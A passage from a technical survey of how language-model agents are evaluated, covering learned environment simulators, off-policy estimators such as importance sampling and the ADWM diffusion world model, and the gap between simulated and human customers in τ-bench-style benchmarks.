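No reference made the simulator worse, but with Llama as the reference the total gain was only about one task. Qwen3-8B gained the most when it was its own reference, so the simulator might have adapted to that model. The Llama-based simulators are evidence against a general bias of this kind, because with Qwen3-8B as the reference, their average gain was larger for the two GPT agents (0.078) than for the two Qwen agents (0.040).

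The reference also differs from the tested agents in that it scores the action directly, while they write out their reasoning before they act. This could matter because Che and colleagues found that their trained agents differed from the untrained one much more in the actions they chose after reasoning than in how they scored actions directly.

### Comparing the actions an agent chooses

A more direct approach is to let an agent choose an action on each version of the page and compare the two. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, do this for a simulator of Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The simulator first describes in words how an action changes the screen, and then an image model draws the new screen. To test the description, a frozen agent chooses an action from the real screenshot and another from the simulator's text. Their action consistency score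 is

$$0.25 \times \text{same type of action} + 0.25 \times \text{same status} + 0.50 \times \text{same details}$$

Each term is 1 or 0. The status records whether the agent considers the task finished, and the details include which button it clicks. Positions have a tolerance of 25 pixels. An agent that clicks the wrong button can still score 0.5.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the score was 0.499 for an untrained model, 0.545 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.564 after reinforcement learning. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 0.386 to 0.437 and then 0.473. Guan and colleagues used the score only for evaluation. Their training reward was a rating from a language model that compared the predicted description with a reference, minus a penalty for unsuitable length. Greater consistency only slightly helped an agent that used the simulated screens to choose between actions. On 100 samples,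 reinforcement learning raised the share of correct choices from 42.8% to 43.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 45.6% to 47.0% for Gemini.

In their perturbation test, Huang and colleagues simplified this score to 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. It correctly ranked pages missing the target below pages missing irrelevant products, but it was noisy. The agent chose the same action only 74% of the time even when the page had not changed. A yes-or-no score is also harder to train on, because all five predictions for a history may get the same mark, whereas likelihoods still differ when the chosen action stays the same. For evaluation, though, comparing chosen actions lets the tester use the agent of interest and have it reason first, and it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

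*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, extends the comparison to whole episodes in 125 games and control tasks. A frozen policy receives only the simulator's predicted frames, but its actions also run in the real environment. The score is the real reward the policy collects this way, divided by the reward it collects when given real frames. This is the consistency ratio with rewards in place of success rates, except that in environments with random events the simulator receives the real observations at fixed intervals. Without those updates, a simulator could lose points for predicting a possible future that differed from the real one only by chance.

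## Estimating an agent's score from logs alone

Logs from running one agent in the real environment show what it did and how each task ended. A new agent would act differently, but the logs still contain evidence about its success rate. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate that rate from the logs, without running the new agent in the real environment. The classical methods predate language-model agents, and most of them fail on long text rollouts.

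### The value to estimate

The log holds *N* rollouts by the old agent, the behavior policy $\pi_b$. The goal is the value of the new agent, the evaluation policy $\pi_e$, which is its average total reward over the rollouts it would produce itself:

$$J(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi_e}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward is 1 for completing the task, $J$ is the real success rate.

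The probability that an agent $\pi$ produces a particular rollout is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mu(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting observation, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the agent's probability of taking action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and $P$ is the environment's probability of giving the next response. Nobody knows $P$, but it is the same for both agents. An estimator can therefore compare the agents so that $P$ cancels out, or it can learn $P$ from the log.

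### Importance sampling

Dividing the new agent's probability for a logged rollout by the old agent's cancels $\mu$ and $P$ and leaves the importance weight. Importance sampling multiplies each logged result by its weight and takes the average:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_e(a_t\,|\,h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\,|\,h_t)}, \qquad \rho_{1:T} = \rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T, \qquad \hat J_{IS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho^{(i)}_{1:T}\,R^{(i)}$$

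Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two agents' probabilities at step *t*, $\rho_{1:T}$ is the rollout's weight, and $R^{(i)}$ is the total reward of rollout *i*. A rollout that the new agent would produce twice as often counts double. The method needs no model of the environment, and it is unbiased if the old agent had some chance of taking every action the new agent might take.

Importance sampling weights each logged rollout by the product of its per-step probability ratios between the new agent and the old one, and this product can become extremely large over a long rollout. If the new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, a 50-step rollout has a weight of $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million.

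Such a rollout would be very rare, but the estimate becomes unreliable long before one turns up. Suppose each of 50 turns offers two actions. The old agent picks at random, and the new one picks the first action 75% of the time, so each ratio is 1.5 or 0.5. A typical logged rollout, with 25 actions of each kind, has a weight of 0.0008. In most of its own rollouts, the new agent takes the first action at least 37 times, which the old agent does about once in 2,100 rollouts. The weights average 1, but their variance is $1.25^{50} - 1$, or about 70,000. Even if every logged rollout succeeded, so that the right answer was 1, an estimate from 10,000 rollouts would have a standard error of about 2.6.

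A common refinement weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. This makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward is still multiplied by every ratio. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that the refinement does not always reduce the variance for tasks of limited length. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) states that, under some assumptions, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

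### Ratios for actions made of text

The probability that a language model takes an action is the product of its token probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that small differences between two models add up within a single long response. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal these probabilities.

Even when the probabilities are available, they can be unreliable. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fed logged responses back into language models to get each token's probability. They summarised the weights by the effective sample size, $(\sum W)^2 / \sum W^2$, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. For a copy of the model that had produced the log, all the weights should have been equal and the effective sample size 100% of the log, but it was only 26%.

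An agent's log may also contain actions that the agent never wrote. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an ALFWorld step in which the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." The command was invalid because the agent was already there, so the logging software executed the valid command with the most words in common, "go to cabinet 1". The correct probability of that logged action is the total probability of every text the software would have converted into it, and no one can list all those texts.

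An agent that always chooses its most likely action causes a more basic problem. Its log contains only one action for each history, and weighting the log can't recover the results of other actions.

### Weighted importance sampling

The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts:

$$\hat J_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i \rho^{(i)}_{1:T}\,R^{(i)}}{\sum_i \rho^{(i)}_{1:T}}$$

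This keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest logged results, but it introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows. On long rollouts, one weight is often far larger than all the others combined, so the estimate is close to the result of that one rollout. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the estimate will then be close to 0 or 1 whatever the agent's real success rate.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the weighted form on single responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They compared five model set-ups, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and used GPT-5's grades as the reference. Weighted importance sampling ordered pairs of set-ups correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the method still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly.

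They had expected smoothing to work, and they attribute its failure to poor coverage. For each set-up, they defined a region containing the most probable 90% of its own responses. For set-ups that differed meaningfully from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in that region. Smoothing spreads the weights more evenly over the logged responses, but it can't supply the missing ones. They advise against relying on logs unless at least 70% of the logged responses fall in the region, and only near-copies of the logging model reached that threshold. Coverage is probably worse for agents, because one different early action can lead to pages that the old agent never visited.

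### The direct method and fitted Q evaluation

The direct method learns from the log what tends to follow each action and applies this to the new agent. One version, described by Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, fits a model $\hat P$ of the environment and calculates the new agent's value in it. With *M* simulated rollouts, the estimate is

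$$\hat J_{DM} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat R(\hat\tau_m), \qquad \hat\tau_m \text{ generated by } \pi_e \text{ and } \hat P$$

A learned simulator fine-tuned on an old agent's logs, like the simulators of Li and colleagues, is a direct method in this sense. It doesn't use importance weights, which can become very large, so its estimates vary little. Jiang and Li warn that this method's bias is hard to measure from the log.

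Fitted Q evaluation avoids predicting pages. It trains a network to estimate $Q(h,a)$, the total reward to expect if action *a* follows history *h* and the new agent then takes over. The core step, repeated many times over the logged transitions, is

$$Q_{k+1}(h_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\sum_{a}\pi_e(a \mid h_{t+1})\,Q_k(h_{t+1},a)$$

The first pass learns the value of final actions, the second learns the value of the actions before them, and so on. This lets the method combine parts of different rollouts. Suppose the old agent opened the right shirt's page in one rollout and then went back without buying. Fitted Q evaluation can still give that page a high value if the new agent would buy there and buying from similar pages succeeded in other rollouts.

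If no logged rollout contains such a purchase, the network's estimate of its value is a guess, and the next pass uses that guess as data for the previous step, so errors spread backwards through the task. The sum over actions is also hard to compute for language models, because they can write endlessly many actions. The tester would have to sample some from the new agent at every logged history.

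### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted logged results to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(h_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(h_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\hat V(h_t)$ is the model's prediction for the new agent, $\hat Q(h_t,a_t)$ is its prediction for the logged action, $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio at that step, and $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the corrected estimate for the rest of the rollout. If at the last step the model predicts 0.5 for the new agent and 0.4 for the logged action, the ratio is 1.5, and the task succeeds, the estimate is 0.5 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 1.4. No success rate can be that high, but the average of such estimates over many rollouts is unbiased if the ratios are right. The estimator is called doubly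 robust because the average is also unbiased if the ratios are wrong but the model is correct.

In one of Jiang and Li's tests, a simulated car with three possible actions had 100 steps to get up a hill. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than either form of importance sampling for all four policies they scored. But an agent that writes text has far more than three actions, and the ratios still multiply from step to step. The correction can be enormous if the ratios are large, and it vanishes if they are nearly zero for every logged rollout, which leaves the model's bias in place. Xiang and colleagues found that the correction vanished in a simulation with 1,000 graded examples and little overlap between the old and new models.

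Jiang and Li also proved that no cleverer unbiased method can avoid this without extra knowledge. In their hardest case, the state is the whole history and the reward comes only at the end, which is also the usual situation of a language-model agent. The variance of any unbiased estimate from one rollout is then at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t[V(h_t)]\big]$$

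*H* is the number of steps, and $\mathrm{Var}_t[V(h_t)]$ is how much the new agent's expected score varies with chance in the environment's latest response. In the example with two actions, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 each turn. The bound is small if the environment's responses are nearly deterministic, as in TextWorld, but reaching it requires a perfect $\hat Q$. In other environments, a tester has to accept some bias or add assumptions about how the environment works.

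### New responses without probabilities

Landesberg and Narayan found that the weighted correction did not help. Their direct method had each set-up write new responses to the old prompts, then scored them with a language-model judge calibrated on a small set of reference grades. This method ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% for doubly robust estimation, which adds the weighted correction.

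Xiang and colleagues also begin with new responses, but they replace the probability ratios with a measure of similarity in meaning. An encoder turns each prompt and response into a vector. Their method, OTROPE, then chooses weights $w_i$ that make the old, human-graded responses resemble the new ones as closely as possible:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g^*(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

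The first term is a language-model judge's average grade $\hat g$ for the *N* new responses $\tilde z_j$. The second is the judge's weighted error on the *n* old responses $z_i$, which also have human grades $g^*$. In the basic version, each new response's share of the weight goes to the most similar old response, so an old response that is not the closest match for any new one has no influence. The method does not require the old model's probabilities.

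Both methods work on single responses because the new model can answer a prompt from the log. An agent can do this only for its first action. After that, it needs the environment's response to its previous action, and the log doesn't contain that response if the action is new.

### A simulator that predicts vectors

ADWM, the method of Liu and colleagues, fills this gap with a simulator trained only on the old agent's log, which makes it a direct method. The simulators of Li and colleagues generate pages, but ADWM's predicts latent states. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, a short vector of numbers (64 for WebShop), and the simulator predicts the next vector.

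A diffusion model makes the predictions. It is trained on real examples mixed with random noise and learns to identify the noise. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually.

1. A small network, the projector, converts the latent state into eight soft tokens. These are vectors of the same size as those a language model uses internally for words, but they need not correspond to any real word.
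2. The agent receives the soft tokens in place of the page and writes an action. Software maps the text to a valid command.
3. The diffusion model generates the next latent state in 50 rounds of noise removal.
4. A reward head, another small network, predicts the reward. A termination head predicts whether the task has ended, and the rollout stops if it gives a probability of at least 0.5.

The estimate is the average total predicted reward, as in the formula for the direct method. The average is usually over 32 rollouts, each of which has at most 30 turns.

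The algorithm in the paper's appendix has a different final step. For each rollout, it takes the highest similarity between a predicted state and a "success bank", then returns the average across rollouts. If the tests used this algorithm, the results are not predicted rewards, and there is no reason to expect them to match success rates.

Liu and colleagues present noise removal as a remedy for accumulating errors because the model does not write a page token by token. They acknowledge that errors can still carry over from one turn to the next.

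### Three factors in each prediction

In ADWM, the probability of the next response is proportional to a product of three factors:

$$\tilde q(o_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t) \propto p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(a_t \mid o_{t+1},h_t)^{\omega}\; C(o_{t+1})^{\eta}$$

The first factor is how common the response is in the log after this history, whatever the action. The second is how likely the action is, given the history and the response. If $\omega$ is 1, Bayes' rule combines them into $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t)$, an ordinary prediction of what follows the action. The tests used $\omega = 2$, so if the action is twice as likely given one response as given another, the second factor gives the first response four times the weight. This strengthens the effect of the action but departs from the probabilities in the log.

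The third factor, the continuation factor, depends on what the agent would do next:

$$C(o_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{u=t+1}^{T}\log \pi_e(a_u \mid h_u)\Big)\Big]$$

The average is over the continuations that are likely under the model of the log. $C$ is large if the new agent assigns high probability to the actions in those continuations.

A diffusion model needs to know only in which direction to change its noisy vector. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor adds its own direction:

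$$s = (1+\lambda)\,s_\theta(z \mid h_t,a_t) - \lambda\,s_\theta(z \mid h_t) + \eta_k\,\alpha\,\nabla\sum_{u}\log\pi_e(\hat a_u \mid h_u)$$

The network $s_\theta$ computes the first two terms, one with the action as input and one without it. Training sometimes hides the action so that the network learns both cases. The value of $\omega$ is $1+\lambda$. For the last term, the method simulates five further steps from its current best estimate of the next state, then computes which small changes to that state would make the agent's own actions there more probable. The strength $\eta_k$ increases as the estimate gets clearer.

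### Letting the agent steer the environment

The continuation factor changes the environment to suit the agent under test. A real store's search results depend on the query, not on what the shopper would do after reading them.

The exact correction from the old agent to the new one is the product of the ratios $\pi_e/\pi_b$. Liu and colleagues treat $\pi_b$ as unknown and leave it out, arguing that this keeps predictions close to the log. Even with a perfect model of the log and $\alpha = 1$, their formula does not give exactly the new agent's distribution, although they state that it does. The old agent's probabilities remain in the formula as an extra factor, which they drop in their proof when calculating the normalising constant. With the full ratios, $C$ would be an average of importance weights, which is always 1, so the continuation factor would disappear, leaving $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t)$.

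Suppose, for example, that a search finds a suitable shirt 30% of the time. When it does, both agents click on the shirt, and the new agent gives the next logged action an average probability of 0.9. When it doesn't, the next move is less obvious, and the average is 0.3. With $\alpha$ and $\eta$ equal to 1 and one step of lookahead, the two kinds of page have weights of 0.3 × 0.9 and 0.7 × 0.3, so the factor raises the share of searches that find the shirt from 30% to 56%. With $\eta = 0.5$, the highest value in the tests, the share is 43%. For another agent that gives the logged actions the same average probability on both pages, the share stays at 30%.

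The two agents would type the same query but shop in different stores. Errors that differ between agents in this way can reverse their ranking. They favor the agent that is more confident in familiar situations, which may not be the better agent.

Removing the continuation term lowered ADWM's rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 in WebShop and from 1.00 to 0.90 in ScienceWorld, so steering seems to have helped in these tests. But nearly all the tests compare versions of one agent, and the same language model does the steering for every version, so they provide little evidence about whether steering favours one model over another.

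### Six tests with few agents

Liu and colleagues tested ADWM in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents were small published models that other researchers had fine-tuned. The logs contained no rollouts by the agent under test. Each simulator learned from 256 to 744 rollouts, while Li and colleagues used 40,000 or more for each of their main simulators.

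The tests are also harder than comparing nearly identical agents. When half of the actions were random, the importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

In five of the six configurations, the ranking compares five versions of a single agent with different levels of noise. At each turn, a random valid action replaces the agent's own with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The sixth pools the versions of two HotpotQA agents, for a total of ten. The rank correlation between ADWM's estimates and the real scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The best classical method, weighted importance sampling, averaged 0.48.

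The table shows the five single-agent configurations. The last column gives the correlation, calculated from the published real scores, for a rule that ignores the agent and ranks lower noise levels above higher ones.

| Configuration | Real score, no noise → all noise | ADWM estimate | ADWM's rho | Rho from noise level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 → 0.065 | 0.508 → 0.364 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
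| ScienceWorld | 0.141 → 0.016 | 0.589 → 0.478 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first version of agent | 0.153 → 0.000 | 0.554 → 0.541 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, third version of agent | 0.250 → 0.000 | 0.792 → 0.778 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.073 → 0.032 | 0.484 → 0.458 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The simple rule ties with ADWM twice and beats it three times. ADWM instead estimates the effect of the random actions by simulating them, and its positive correlations are evidence that it can do so. But developers rarely need a simulator to learn that random actions lower an agent's score.

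Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in the test. Their first version of fitted Q evaluation used a formula whose value falls linearly as noise increases, and it scored about 0.9 in every configuration. They rightly treated this as an artefact and removed it, after which the method's mean correlation was 0.10. But ADWM's 0.82 comes from the same noise levels, so it should be treated with the same caution.

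Only the pooled HotpotQA configuration, which has a correlation of 0.81, compares different agents. Noise probably accounts for much of the ranking even there, and the correlation does not show whether ADWM ranked the two agents correctly at equal noise.

### Weak baselines and wide intervals

ADWM's lead over the classical methods is partly due to how Liu and colleagues implemented them. Their direct method averages predicted rewards over logged states without considering the new agent's actions, so its correlation within each single-agent configuration is zero by construction. Their fitted Q evaluation assumes that the agent takes whichever action the network rates highest, because the language model doesn't supply a probability for every action. Neither method is a fair test of what a text-generating simulator could do with the same logs.

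The importance-sampling methods failed for the expected reasons. Some doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10²⁰ for scores that should lie between 0 and 1. Weighted importance sampling matched or beat ADWM in three configurations, with correlations of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.90, but its correlation was 0 in both ALFWorld configurations. The researchers attribute its high correlations to a numerical accident, because many weights were too small for the computer to represent and became tied.

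With five items per configuration, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00 for the first ALFWorld agent and from 0.00 to 1.00 for the ScienceWorld agent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.037 for a correlation of 0.90, but the exact value for five items is 0.083. The ranking by real scores is also uncertain. In WebShop, the agent scored 0.073 without noise and 0.085 with 25% noise. Each score comes from 64 to 128 real episodes, so chance could easily produce that difference.

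The main correlations use estimates averaged over five simulation runs. For the third ALFWorld agent, the individual runs had correlations of −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80. A developer who ran the simulation once might have concluded that random actions help. The five runs also share one trained simulator, so they don't show how much retraining it would change the results.

### No usable success rates

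The estimates in the table are far from the real scores. Across 25 points, ADWM's average estimate is 0.55, while the average real score is 0.08. The differences between estimates are also wrong. As noise increased from 0 to 100%, the first ALFWorld agent's real success rate fell by 15 points, but its estimate fell by only about one point.

Both ALFWorld configurations include an agent that takes only random actions. This agent never succeeds in the real game, yet ADWM's estimates for it are 0.541 in one configuration and 0.778 in the other. The two simulators learned from different logs, so a developer cannot compare ADWM's estimates between simulators, even when they simulate the same environment. Liu and colleagues describe the value estimates as accurate in their abstract, but these numbers do not support that description. They list as a limitation that rank correlation does not measure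 calibration, and they suggest using ADWM to rank agents offline before doing a small number of real runs.

A developer could not detect a bad simulator from the usual training measures. The researchers found no consistent relation between a simulator's prediction losses on held-out logs and the accuracy of its estimates. Small design choices can also have large effects. When the researchers halved the latent state for WebShop from 64 numbers to 32, the correlation fell from 0.90 to −1.00.

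### What the agent can read, and what access ADWM needs

A ranking of agents should reflect how well they use what they read, but ADWM's soft tokens may carry too little information for that. Liu and colleagues checked the projector by measuring how often its output could be matched to the correct observation in a batch of eight, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The rate was 71.5% for HotpotQA and 39.4% for ScienceWorld, but only about 10% for WebShop, so the shopping agent probably could not tell from the soft tokens which products were on the page. ADWM still reached a correlation of 0.90 in WebShop, which suggests that this test depends little on the agent's ability to read.

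Grouping actions into broad types also loses information. In HotpotQA, the simulator distinguishes only four types: search, lookup, finish and unknown. It treats searches for different articles as the same action, so it can't reward the agent with the better query.

ADWM needs access to the evaluated agent's internals, although Liu and colleagues call the agent a black box. The projector learns to match the agent's input embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. The agent must accept soft tokens in place of text, and the steering term requires gradients through the model. Each new agent also needs its own projector, which takes 10 to 20 minutes to train. ADWM is practical when the developer has the model's weights, but it can't score an agent built on a commercial model that only accepts and returns text. Such an agent can still act in a simulator that responds in text.

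## When the simulated part of the environment is a person

In most benchmarks for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li and colleagues count a user's predicted reply as one kind of output from a text world model, alongside web pages and tool results. Unlike a tool result, a customer's reply has no single correct version, so to check a simulated customer, a tester has to give the same tasks to real people and see whether the agent does as well with them.

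### A real database and a simulated customer

The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard exists, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to find this out by asking, look up the order, follow the store's policies and make the exchange. A program then checks whether the final database exactly matches the expected one and whether the agent's messages contain the required information.

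The tools and the database are ordinary code, so the benchmark avoids the made-up products and lost changes that can occur with simulated tools and pages. If a tester replaces the simulated customer but keeps the agent, the tasks and the program, any change in the success rate beyond chance comes from the customer. The result can still be unfair to the agent. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong keyboard and the agent complies, the final database will not match the expected one, and the agent will fail the task.

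### The same tasks with real people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail tasks, first changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose these by running every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, grouping the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and taking three from each group. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

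The 5-point difference conceals larger errors at individual levels. Seshadri and colleagues measure these with a version of expected calibration error (ECE), a statistic usually applied to predicted probabilities:

$$ECE = \sum_{i} w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. The ECE is a weighted mean absolute gap, taken over difficulty levels instead of agents. For the American participants it was 15.1 points. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. It overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but 39.0%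 of the time with people.

Part of the first gap is probably an artefact, because the simulated results also define the levels. A task with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row 17% of the time, so the lowest level is likely to include tasks that the agent can sometimes complete. A second set of simulated runs would probably have scored above zero on these tasks too. This effect doesn't easily explain the gap at the 60% level, because that level is already close to the average for all retail tasks.

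*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all 31 of its simulated customers. The study also used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and all 165 tasks, with 451 human participants in three separate groups. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or humans, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

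The study also compared its three groups of people with one another. The ECE between human groups was 8.1 points, while the median for the 31 simulated customers was 12.3. Simulated customers are therefore worse stand-ins than another group of people, but much of the measured error would remain even with real customers.

### Which people the simulated customer resembles

Seshadri and colleagues divided the American participants into white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

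| Human customers | Agent's success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
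| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two dialect groups remained significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. A simulated average of 50% cannot match the success rates of both dialect groups, though it is close to the first group's. A developer who relied on it would not learn that the agent succeeds less often with AAVE speakers.

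The smaller differences in ECE deserve less weight. Each combination of age with dialect or country had about 40 participants (22 for the oldest AAVE group), who each attempted four tasks. With so few attempts per level, even a perfectly calibrated simulator would show an ECE of 4 or 5 points by chance.

Giving the simulated customer a local name and city lowered the ECE by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants and left it almost unchanged for Nigerian participants.

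### Sounding human and producing human results

Simulated customers are wordier and more polite than real ones. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, and people did in 15% of theirs. In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the person typed only a name and postcode when asked for them, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, mentioned without being asked that it had no order number, and finished in three turns.

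A simulated customer that behaves more like a person often doesn't give more accurate success rates. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the ECE was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, but its communication style scored only 26 out of 100 for similarity to people. Human groups scored 87 against each other. GPT-5.1's reactions when things went wrong were the closest to people's, but its ECE was 17.2 points.

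Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, its messages became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended, but its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) likewise found that simulation methods rank differently by human likeness than by agreement with real outcomes. The paper's method turns a recorded conversation into a vector, then turns the vector into written instructions for the model playing the customer. In tests on 483 human conversations, it reproduced success rates and types of failure better than other persona-based methods. However, when the method replays a particular person, the vector comes from that person's completed conversation and could carry information about the outcome. Training discourages this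 leakage but can't guarantee its absence, so agreement on individual replays may be partly due to it. The method can also sample new customers, which avoids this problem.

### Errors by the customer and errors by the judge

When a simulated conversation fails, the customer may be responsible. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault.

| Source of the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
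|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Real customers cause more of the failures than simulated customers do, because they misunderstand instructions or follow only part of them. Testing with a simulated customer that never made mistakes would better isolate the agent's ability, but would predict less accurately how often real conversations succeed.

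Customer errors can also go unnoticed in successful conversations. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from successors to τ-bench. The average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer, and from 58.8% to 88.6% in retail. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken its instructions. In one telecom task, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its simulated phone but never did, and the agent still passed.

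The simulated customer's most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the success rate by only about 4 points on average, but it saved the agent about one tool call in successful conversations, so the agent got nearly the same score for an easier task. When the customer abandoned its goal or accepted an outcome it should have refused, success fell by about 51 points. The success rate is therefore a good indicator of the second kind of error and a poor indicator of the first. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model judged the violations and Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per customer.

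A judge can also score a finished conversation wrongly. *GAUGE* had three people rate 150 simulated conversations from the customer's point of view. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the program's check, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so satisfaction was not a useful sign of success. In one conversation, the agent told the customer that it had changed all the pending T-shirt orders. The raters were fairly satisfied, but one order was unchanged, and nobody could have known this from the messages alone. A language-model judge that also read the tool calls did better. In a larger set where 40.2% of conversations failed, only 20.0% of those it accepted had failed.

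The program's verdict can also be disputed. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the people who played the customer judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the program's check were successful. Some of these people may have missed a wrong database entry, and in other cases the program may have rejected a valid alternative. The tasks can be faulty too. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

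Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judging to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% is left. Caban presents this as a heuristic rather than a theorem. The limit can be too low for success rates, because the errors from an overly helpful simulated customer and an overly strict judge may partly cancel out.

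### Replacing the simulated customer

An experiment in *GAUGE* helps separate the simulated customer's effect from the judge's. It tested 12 configurations of one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, four of them deliberately weakened, on retail tasks, and changed only the model playing the customer. When that model changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4, the average success rate, checked mostly by a program, fell from 0.32 to 0.21, with 216 conversations for each customer.

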